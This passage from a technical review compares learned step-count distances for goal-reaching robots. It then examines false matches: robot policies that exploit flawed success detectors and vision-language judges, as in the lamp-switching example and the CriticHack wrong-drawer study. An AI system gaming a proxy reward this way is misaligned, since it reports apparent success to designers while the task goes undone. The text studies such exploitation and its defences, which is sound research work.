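Zheng and colleagues also tested a real robot arm, which few papers in this area do. Each goal was a photograph, and the recordings showed only single actions, such as moving one object or opening a drawer. In 15 trials per task, the multistep method succeeded 12 times at moving one object, 10 times with two, 4 times with three and twice with four. The best of three other methods succeeded 10, 6, 1 and 0 times. When the task was to open a drawer and then put a toy mushroom inside, the multistep method succeeded 5 times and the best alternative once. The method can therefore combine recorded actions into a longer task that no recording showed, but it usually fails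 with three or more objects.

### Values that leak through walls

A learned distance also has to cover pairs of states that aren't in the recordings, and the network's design affects its estimates for those pairs. When Kang and colleagues plotted the values that several methods had learned in an ant maze, a standard method with an ordinary network gave high values to places just across a wall from the goal. In the house, the same error would make the learned distance from the block to the mark too short while the block is still in the west room.

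To find the cause, Kang and colleagues swapped the networks of the two methods. A quasimetric network reduced the leak in the standard method, while quasimetric reinforcement learning failed with an ordinary network. The network's design was therefore responsible for the better values in the maze. With a robot arm, however, quasimetric reinforcement learning almost never succeeded, and using a quasimetric network in the standard method tended to lower its success rate. They suggest that the constraint hinders training. Although the optimal distance is a quasimetric, the rough estimates learned before reaching it need not be.

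Their alternative, the Latent Alignment Network, uses separate encoders for states and goals:

V(s, g) = −‖φ_S(s) − φ_G(g)‖.

This is an ordinary straight-line distance between two vectors, but it needn't be symmetric, because the same state has one vector as a state and another as a goal. The drawback is that a state's distance from itself may not be 0. In the ledge example, suppose the vectors lie on a single axis, with the upper floor at 0 and the lower floor at 9 as states, and at 0 and 5 as goals. When the goal is the upper floor, the distance is 9 from the lower floor and 0 from the upper floor, a difference of 9. When the goal is the lower floor, the distance is 5 from the upper floor and 4 from the lower floor, a difference of 1. Both differences are right, and the policy learns only from differences in value. But a block already on the lower floor is still at a distance of 4 from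 that goal. This problem can't be avoided, because if every state were at distance 0 from itself, the two encoders would produce the same vectors and the distance would be symmetric. A fixed threshold on this distance is therefore not a reliable test of whether the robot has arrived.

The full method, Latent-Aligned Value Learning (LAVL), adds separate policies for choosing subgoals and for reaching them, as in HIQL. In some tasks it also penalises the network when the value changes by more than about one or two steps' worth between consecutive recorded states. In the giant maze with the moving point, this penalty raised the success rate from 35% to 95%. But the penalty would be wrong at the ledge, where a single push takes the block from 0 to 9 steps from the mark.

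| Success rate (%) | Standard value learning | Quasimetric RL | LAVL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, large maze, short recordings | 18 | 18 | 92 |
| Ant, giant maze, short recordings | 0 | 0 | 82 |
| Arm, one cube | 53 | 5 | 83 |
| Arm, two cubes | 36 | 1 | 42 |
| Arm, three cubes | 1 | 0 | 11 |
| Scene with drawer, window and locks | 42 | 5 | 88 |

LAVL ranked first or tied for first on 20 of the 22 OGBench datasets that Kang and colleagues tested. Its lead depends partly on how they ran a competing method, CGCIVL. The published version of CGCIVL uses hand-picked features, such as map coordinates, on some tasks and a single policy without subgoals on others. Kang and colleagues used learned features and subgoals on every task, which lowered CGCIVL's score on the single-cube task from 84% to 23%. CGCIVL's original scores are higher than LAVL's on three datasets, including the one-cube and two-cube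 tasks.

The new network seems to account for much of the result. When Kang and colleagues used a quasimetric or symmetric network in LAVL instead, performance in an ant maze stayed about the same, but success in the scene task fell from 88% to below 20%. Quasimetric networks can still work for manipulation, since the multistep method uses one and reaches 77% on the same task. The drop probably comes from combining the network with a particular way of training it.

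### Describing the goal by its distances

Step counts can also change what the policy receives as its goal. Park and colleagues describe a goal by its temporal distances from every other state. In a world with K states, their dual goal representation is the vector

φ(g) = [d(s₁, g), d(s₂, g), …, d(s_K, g)].

The vector of distances from every state to a goal contains enough information for an optimal policy, because only the goal itself has a distance of 0. It also leaves out some irrelevant details. Suppose two photographs show the block on the mark, one on a sunny day and one on a cloudy day. If the weather has no effect on what the robot can do or on what counts as success, each state is as far from one goal as from the other, so the two vectors are identical.

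The proof assumes that each picture comes from exactly one underlying state and that success depends only on this state. Under these assumptions, the representation keeps whatever changes the distances between states and treats the rest as noise. A broken vase isn't noise, because no sequence of actions leads from a room with a broken vase to one with an intact vase. A lamp that the robot can switch on and off isn't noise either, even if the owner doesn't care about it, because the owner's wishes don't affect the distances.

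A real environment has too many states to list, so the method learns a value of the form ψ(s)ᵀφ(g) from recordings and gives the policy the vector φ(g) in place of the goal. Park and colleagues report consistent improvements across 20 OGBench tasks, some of which use camera images.

In *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) questioned whether the distances cause this improvement. In five simulated mazes, they computed the exact distances to a goal from up to 256 landmarks and gave them to the policy in place of the learned vector. In nine comparisons, the exact distances were clearly better than the learned vector twice, clearly worse once and indistinguishable from it six times. When they added enough noise to partly reverse the ranking of distant goals, success in the large ant maze hardly changed.

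A final experiment replaced the distances with random numbers, fixed for each square of the maze. In the large ant maze, the agent reached 32% of its goals with the learned vector, 30% with exact distances and 32% with random numbers, compared with 16% with the plain goal. The policy apparently benefited from having a distinctive label for each goal and made little use of the distances.

The same random numbers helped far more when they were attached to the current state to describe where the agent was, raising success by another 40 percentage points. A simpler addition that needs no map, a set of sine and cosine values computed from the agent's coordinates, also raised success, from 32% to 84%. Without any special goal representation, these values gave 71%, so the learned goal vector still added 13 points.

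Sakib and colleagues don't know why the waves help, and they found no such benefit in manipulation tasks or for the moving point. They also worked with exact coordinates, so their results don't show whether the dual representation filters out the weather in a photograph. The results don't conflict with the TwoRoom result, where a better distance greatly improved success, because the planner there minimised the distance itself, whereas here the distances were only an input and the policy learned its own values separately.

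### What the recordings leave out

A step count exists only for a goal that the robot reached. The hard push takes one step when it lands the block on the mark. It fails seven times in ten, but those failures produce no step count, so a distance fitted to the counts would be 1. *ChronoSRL* (Bohlinger and Peters, 2026) therefore uses such a distance only to shape the encoders, not to guide the policy. Two other networks predict when the agent will reach the goal, if it does, and how likely it is to be there at each later step. The policy learns from these predictions, which take failed attempts into account.

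In seven simulated tasks with an ant or a humanoid, the method typically matched the final performance of the best of three earlier methods with less than a third of the training. It can also count an undesirable step as more than one. If breaking the vase counted as five extra steps, the short route would count as 25 steps and the way round as 24, so the robot would go round. The designer would still have to specify the penalty for breaking the vase.

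The counts also say nothing about pairs of states that no recording connects. Suppose some recordings show the block in the west room and others show it in the east room, but in none does it pass through the door. The true distance from the start to the mark is 20 steps, and each method fills the gap in its own way:

- In contrastive training, the pair appears only as a negative example, so its score keeps falling.
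- In quasimetric reinforcement learning, no chain of recorded steps limits the distance, so training pushes the two states as far apart as the network allows.
- ChronoSRL pushes the pair at least 1,000 steps apart with its usual settings. Bohlinger and Peters acknowledge that some such pairs are really closer, and they keep these pairs out of the network that predicts arrival times.
- An ordinary value network may leak through the wall and put the block a couple of steps from the mark.

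An estimate that is too long makes the robot give up on a goal it could reach, and one that is too short makes it push the block against the wall. The estimate alone isn't enough to tell whether it comes from recorded trips or from one of these defaults. The guarantees for quasimetric reinforcement learning, Temporal Metric Distillation and the multistep method all avoid the problem by assuming data that cover the environment. In the house, collecting such data would mean letting the robot push the block over the ledge and break the vase.

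## False matches: when the agent exploits the measure of success

A latent distance, a learned step count and a network that classifies states as "goal" or "not goal" all estimate whether the agent has reached the goal. The agent trains on that estimate, so the estimate is a proxy reward, and it can be wrong. A false match is a non-goal state that the measure scores as the goal. The reward an agent collects there is a false positive. A false negative occurs when the agent is at the goal but gets no reward.

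### Why a search finds the mistakes

Suppose a detector classifies pictures of the house by whether the block is on the mark. It always recognises the goal, but it also reports the goal in 1% of all other states. Anyone who tests it on 100 random pictures will find about one mistake and probably trust it.

A detector that is right 99% of the time can still mislead a planner. LeWorldModel's search compares 9,000 plans over 30 rounds. If the plans were random and one in 10,000 ended with the block on the mark, the search would produce about 90 false matches and an average of 0.9 real successes, so 99% of the plans that scored as successes would be failures. A real search can do worse than random plans, because if the first round finds only false matches, later rounds concentrate on similar plans.

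An agent that learns by trial and error also favors whichever match it can reach soonest. Suppose the detector classifies any picture with the lamp off as the goal, because the block was on the mark in all the dark pictures it was trained on, and the robot can reach the switch in 5 steps. With γ = 0.99, switching off the lamp has a discounted value of 0.951, while delivering the block in 20 steps has a value of 0.818, so the best policy is to switch off the lamp and leave the block where it is. This is reward hacking, even though the owner chose the right goal.

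### False positives do more harm

Lin, Baweja and Held (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*, compared false positives and false negatives by deliberately adding them to the reward. A simulated arm had to move its hand to a point in space, and the true reward was positive within a small distance of that point. In some runs they flipped negative rewards to positive with a fixed probability, and in others they flipped positive rewards to negative. The arm still learned the task with a very large share of false negatives, but its performance dropped sharply as false positives increased.

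One explanation for the greater harm from false positives is that they encourage the agent to return to the wrong place, whereas a false negative does little damage as long as another state near the goal is still rewarded. The rarity of goal states probably matters too. Suppose the agent is at the goal in 10 of 1,000 recorded states. A false-negative rate of 10% removes one of the ten correct rewards. A false-positive rate of 10% adds 99 wrong ones, so 91% of the positive rewards are false.

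The flips in this experiment were random, so the real goal still gave more reward on average than any other state. But a trained detector tends to repeat its mistake on the same state, so the agent can return to that state and be rewarded again.

Lin and colleagues' remedy is to pay only when the camera image is identical to the goal picture. In a continuous world this practically never happens, so the positive rewards come from hindsight relabelling. In 45% of training examples, they replace the goal with the very next image, which matches by definition. They also discard examples with a negative reward if the value network rates them so highly that the agent is probably at the goal already. In a simulated task where an arm had to push a rope into a given shape, only this method and one with access to the true positions became reasonably accurate. Agents that used distances from autoencoders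 or another learned representation found states that scored well without reaching the goal. (Each result rests on two training runs.)

The method has no false positives only if each image comes from a single state. The ceiling camera doesn't meet this condition because it can't see a gouge in the side of the door frame, so a damaged frame and an intact one can produce the same image. False negatives can also delay the agent. Lin and colleagues prove that the agent gets within the tolerance of the goal in at most t₁ + d steps, where t₁ is the shortest time in which any agent could do so and d is the longest trip between two states within the tolerance. If the owner would accept the lamp on or off but the robot can't reach the switch, d is infinite and the bound no longer limits how long the agent takes.

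### Success classifiers on real robots

Another way to judge arrival is to train a classifier on photographs of the finished task and use its estimated probability of success as the reward. Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, warn that an agent trained this way can visit scenes unlike any in the classifier's training data, and that the classifier may score some of these as successes. (This is a different Singh from the author of the TwoRoom experiments.)

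The first of the two remedies they tried was to ask a person. At regular intervals, the system shows the user the state with the highest predicted success since the last question, and the user answers yes or no. Asking about the states where the classifier was least certain worked less well. The policy heads for states with high scores, so false matches do damage there.

The second remedy is to keep giving the classifier new examples of failure. The system treats every state the policy visits as a failure and trains the classifier to tell these states apart from the user's photographs. A false match that the policy exploits is soon included among the failures, and its score drops. But once the policy starts to succeed, its successes also count as failures, and the user's photographs have to outweigh them.

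Singh and colleagues trained a real Sawyer arm from camera images, with 80 photographs of success per task, and tested each policy in ten trials:

| Task | Classifier alone | Human answers | Fresh failures | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a book on a shelf | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

The user answered 25 questions for the mug, 50 for the cloth and 75 for the book, over one and a half to four hours of training. These questions covered less than 0.5% of the states the robot visited. The two remedies probably work better together because each "yes" adds a new example of success, which the fresh failures can't provide.

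### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model takes both images and text, so the user can state the goal as a written instruction instead of providing photographs. *World-Gymnast* (2026), for example, trains robots on videos generated by one model and asks another, GPT-4o, whether a video shows the completed task. It uses the answer, 0 or 1, as the reward.

*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studied an earlier kind of model, which turns the instruction and the agent's behaviour into vectors and rewards the agent according to the angle between them. The rewards stayed high when the researchers negated the instruction or played the recording of the behaviour backwards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent received rewards even for falling off cliffs.

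They compared the effect on learning in *Montezuma's Revenge*, the grid world Minigrid and the survival game Crafter. The table shows the results for the one of their two reward models that judges only the current frame. Higher scores are better.

| Reward, in addition to the game's own | Montezuma | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Bonus for exploring | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
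| Vision-language model | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Vision-language model, strict version | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Strict version and bonus for exploring | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

The agent performed worse with the vision-language reward than with no extra reward. A stricter version gives the reward only once, when the score exceeds a threshold that most known successes pass. It also reduces the reward for any instruction that the model constantly classifies as fulfilled. These changes helped a great deal in Minigrid, but on its own the stricter reward never beat the exploration bonus, and in Crafter it hurt performance even when combined with that bonus.

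Current models can answer the question directly, without comparing vectors, but their answers are still unreliable. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 public sources, 12 of which used real robots. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a model judges correctly. Guessing gives 0.5, and the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77. If it were right on 77% of both successes and failures, and a half-trained robot succeeded in 5% of its attempts, 85% of the positive rewards would be false.

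The models did well when they only had to identify which object had moved, but badly when success depended on contact, such as whether a peg was fully in its hole. None scored above 0.60 on the assembly tasks. When the evidence was ambiguous, they tended to answer "success", although Navasardyan and colleagues read only one model's reasoning in detail. Models trained specifically to detect robot failures did worse than all but the smallest general-purpose model. General-purpose models newer than Gemini 3 Flash now exist and may do better.

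Other evaluations found similar errors. In *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026), models had to sort attempts by how they ended, and the best result for any robot policy was 63%. When the gripper had touched nothing, Gemini 3.1 reported contact more than half the time. In *RoboReward* (2026), Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model built for robotics, gave a failed attempt to open a drawer a score of five out of five and a successful one a score of two.

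An agent can learn to exploit such errors. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) trained an agent to assemble a nut, with a vision-language model as the judge. The reward rose during training, but the agent never completed the task.

### When success and exploitation rise together

The nut example is easy to spot because real success stayed at zero. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a case that is harder to spot. They told a robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet and trained it with Robometer, a published reward model that estimates the probability of success from video frames and the instruction. For comparison, they trained other copies on the simulator's measure of task progress. "Wrong drawer" in the table means the arm opened the upper drawer but not the middle one.

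| Policy | Simulation: success | Simulation: wrong drawer | Real robot: success | Real robot: wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on the simulator's measure | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Robometer looked good on both success rate and overall accuracy, but it was poor at telling successes from wrong-drawer failures. In the attempts recorded before training, it scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but above a random wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time. The overall figure was high because the arm achieved little in most failures, which made them easy to tell from successes.

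Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for training that maximises reward but penalises departures from the starting policy. The best policy under this objective multiplies the probability of each attempt by e^(r/β), where r is the attempt's reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Robometer gave successes an average reward of 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and the remaining failures about 0.18. If β = 1 and every attempt receives its group's average reward, successes grow from 17% to 23% of attempts and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 18%, while the low-scoring failures become less common. A false match can therefore spread even if it scores lower than the real goal, as long as it scores higher than the average of the attempts it can replace.

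This gives designers a test they can run before training. They record the starting policy's attempts, label each one and compare the averages. Luo and colleagues ran the test in nine studies, and its prediction was right every time, although they made two of the predictions after training. In one task, the arm had to stack a red cube and ignore a decoy beside it. The test flagged one of three arrangements of the cubes. Training raised the share of wrong-cube stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and eliminated them in the other two. But the test covers only the kinds of failure that someone has thought to label.

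### False matches in latent planning

A latent planner judges each plan by its predicted outcome, so prediction errors can also create false matches. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) points out that minimizing latent distance does not keep the planner near its training data. The planner can choose a strange sequence of actions because the model wrongly predicts that it will end closer to the goal than any recorded sequence.

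*PhyLatent* (2026) examines such cases by restoring the simulator to the moment of a decision in LeWorldModel's failed attempts to move a cube, then running the plans the model had evaluated. It compares each plan's predicted distance from the goal with the latent distance measured after running it. If the predicted distance is small and the measured distance is large, the predictor is at fault. The comparison can't reveal an encoder that gives the wrong scene the same vector as the goal, because then both distances are small.

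The encoder can also misrepresent the goal image. Bhosikar and colleagues tested LeWorldModel's planner on goal images with changes too slight to see. Over 300 episodes of Push-T, these changes cut its success rate from 87% to 32%, while the rate was 88% with random noise twice as large. In TwoRoom, the altered images cut success from 86% to 38%.

This result shows that stability under random noise doesn't reliably predict how a latent distance behaves under a search. Two pictures that look the same to the owner can have very different vectors. The detector that was wrong on 1% of states similarly looked reliable until a planner used it. The result doesn't show that an agent would find such errors by itself, because the alterations were deliberate and a robot that moves blocks can't repaint its own goal photograph. LeWorldModel's built-in check for unexpected observations didn't catch the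 change because it compares predictions with camera images and doesn't use the goal photograph.

### What the defences cost

A stricter threshold is the easiest defence. *VLAW* (2026) accepts an attempt as a success only if its vision-language judge gives "yes" a probability above 0.8, and reports substantially fewer false positives than with a yes-or-no answer. This also produces more false negatives, but Lin and colleagues' experiment suggests these are usually less harmful. However, a threshold can't separate a false match from a success if both get the same score. Robometer's published training recipe ends an episode when the estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. In one set of the drawer experiments, this test accepted 73% of the successes and 89% of the wrong-drawer failures.

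Ensembles help less than they would if their models made independent mistakes. Navasardyan and colleagues let their three strongest models vote, which scored 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best model alone in that test, at about three times the cost. With independent mistakes, the vote would score about 0.83. On contact-heavy assembly, the vote scored only 0.55. They tested the vote on recorded attempts and didn't train a robot against it, so the result doesn't show how long an ensemble would stay reliable once a policy searches for states that most of its models mistake for success.

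Keeping the agent near its training data protects against strange states but also rules out good solutions that are missing from the data. It doesn't help if the false match is already common. The arm opened the wrong drawer in 14% of attempts before any training, and Luo and colleagues found that gentler training only slowed the increase. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) queries the vision-language model only about attempts that resemble an expert's. This saves calls to the model but requires expert recordings, and the model must still judge the failures that look most like successes.

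The best evidence is for using fresh failures and human answers, which raised success from 0% to 100% on three real tasks, though with only ten trials each. Luo and colleagues also trained a classifier on correctly labelled simulator outcomes, including wrong-drawer failures, and training against it raised success without increasing those failures. Their test before training needs labels for 120 to 512 attempts, while a single training run produces 5,040. Both approaches require a person's time for each new task, and that person can't correct mistakes the camera doesn't show.

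### Comparison with a hand-written reward

Anyone could calculate from the hand-written reward R̃ that shuttling the block earned a higher return than delivering it. The shuttling would also have shown up in the training records as a return too high for any delivery. A goal indicator gives no such warning, because its value always lies between 0 and 1. A robot that turns off the lamp in 5 steps looks the same in the records as one that delivers a block in 5 steps. If the designer measures success with the same detector, the robot will appear to succeed every time.

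The network is also harder to repair than R̃. She could delete the faulty term from R̃, but no single term in the network stands for the lamp. She has to add pictures and retrain it, which may create new errors elsewhere.

However, a false match is easy to confirm once she sees it, because she can tell from a picture whether the block is on the mark without knowing anything about the network. She has no equally quick way to check whether the list of terms in R̃ is complete. Hand-written measures of whether the agent has reached the goal also have false matches. When Singh and colleagues based the reward in the cloth task only on the gripper's distance from its final position, the arm moved the gripper to the right place without draping the cloth.

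Removing false matches still doesn't protect anything the goal leaves out. In one of the most effective repairs, Luo and colleagues took each simulated attempt, put every object that the instruction doesn't name back where it started, rendered new pictures and scored those with Robometer. The arm no longer gained anything by moving the wrong object. In the arrangement where it had learned to stack the wrong cube, it never did so after the repair, and its success rate rose from 19% to 82%. In the house, though, the same repair would stand the vase up again before the reward model scored the room, so the robot would lose no reward by breaking it. Luo and colleagues also tried a rule that would protect the vase: give no reward if any unnamed object had moved. It failed on the drawer task because successful attempts nudged the other drawers too.
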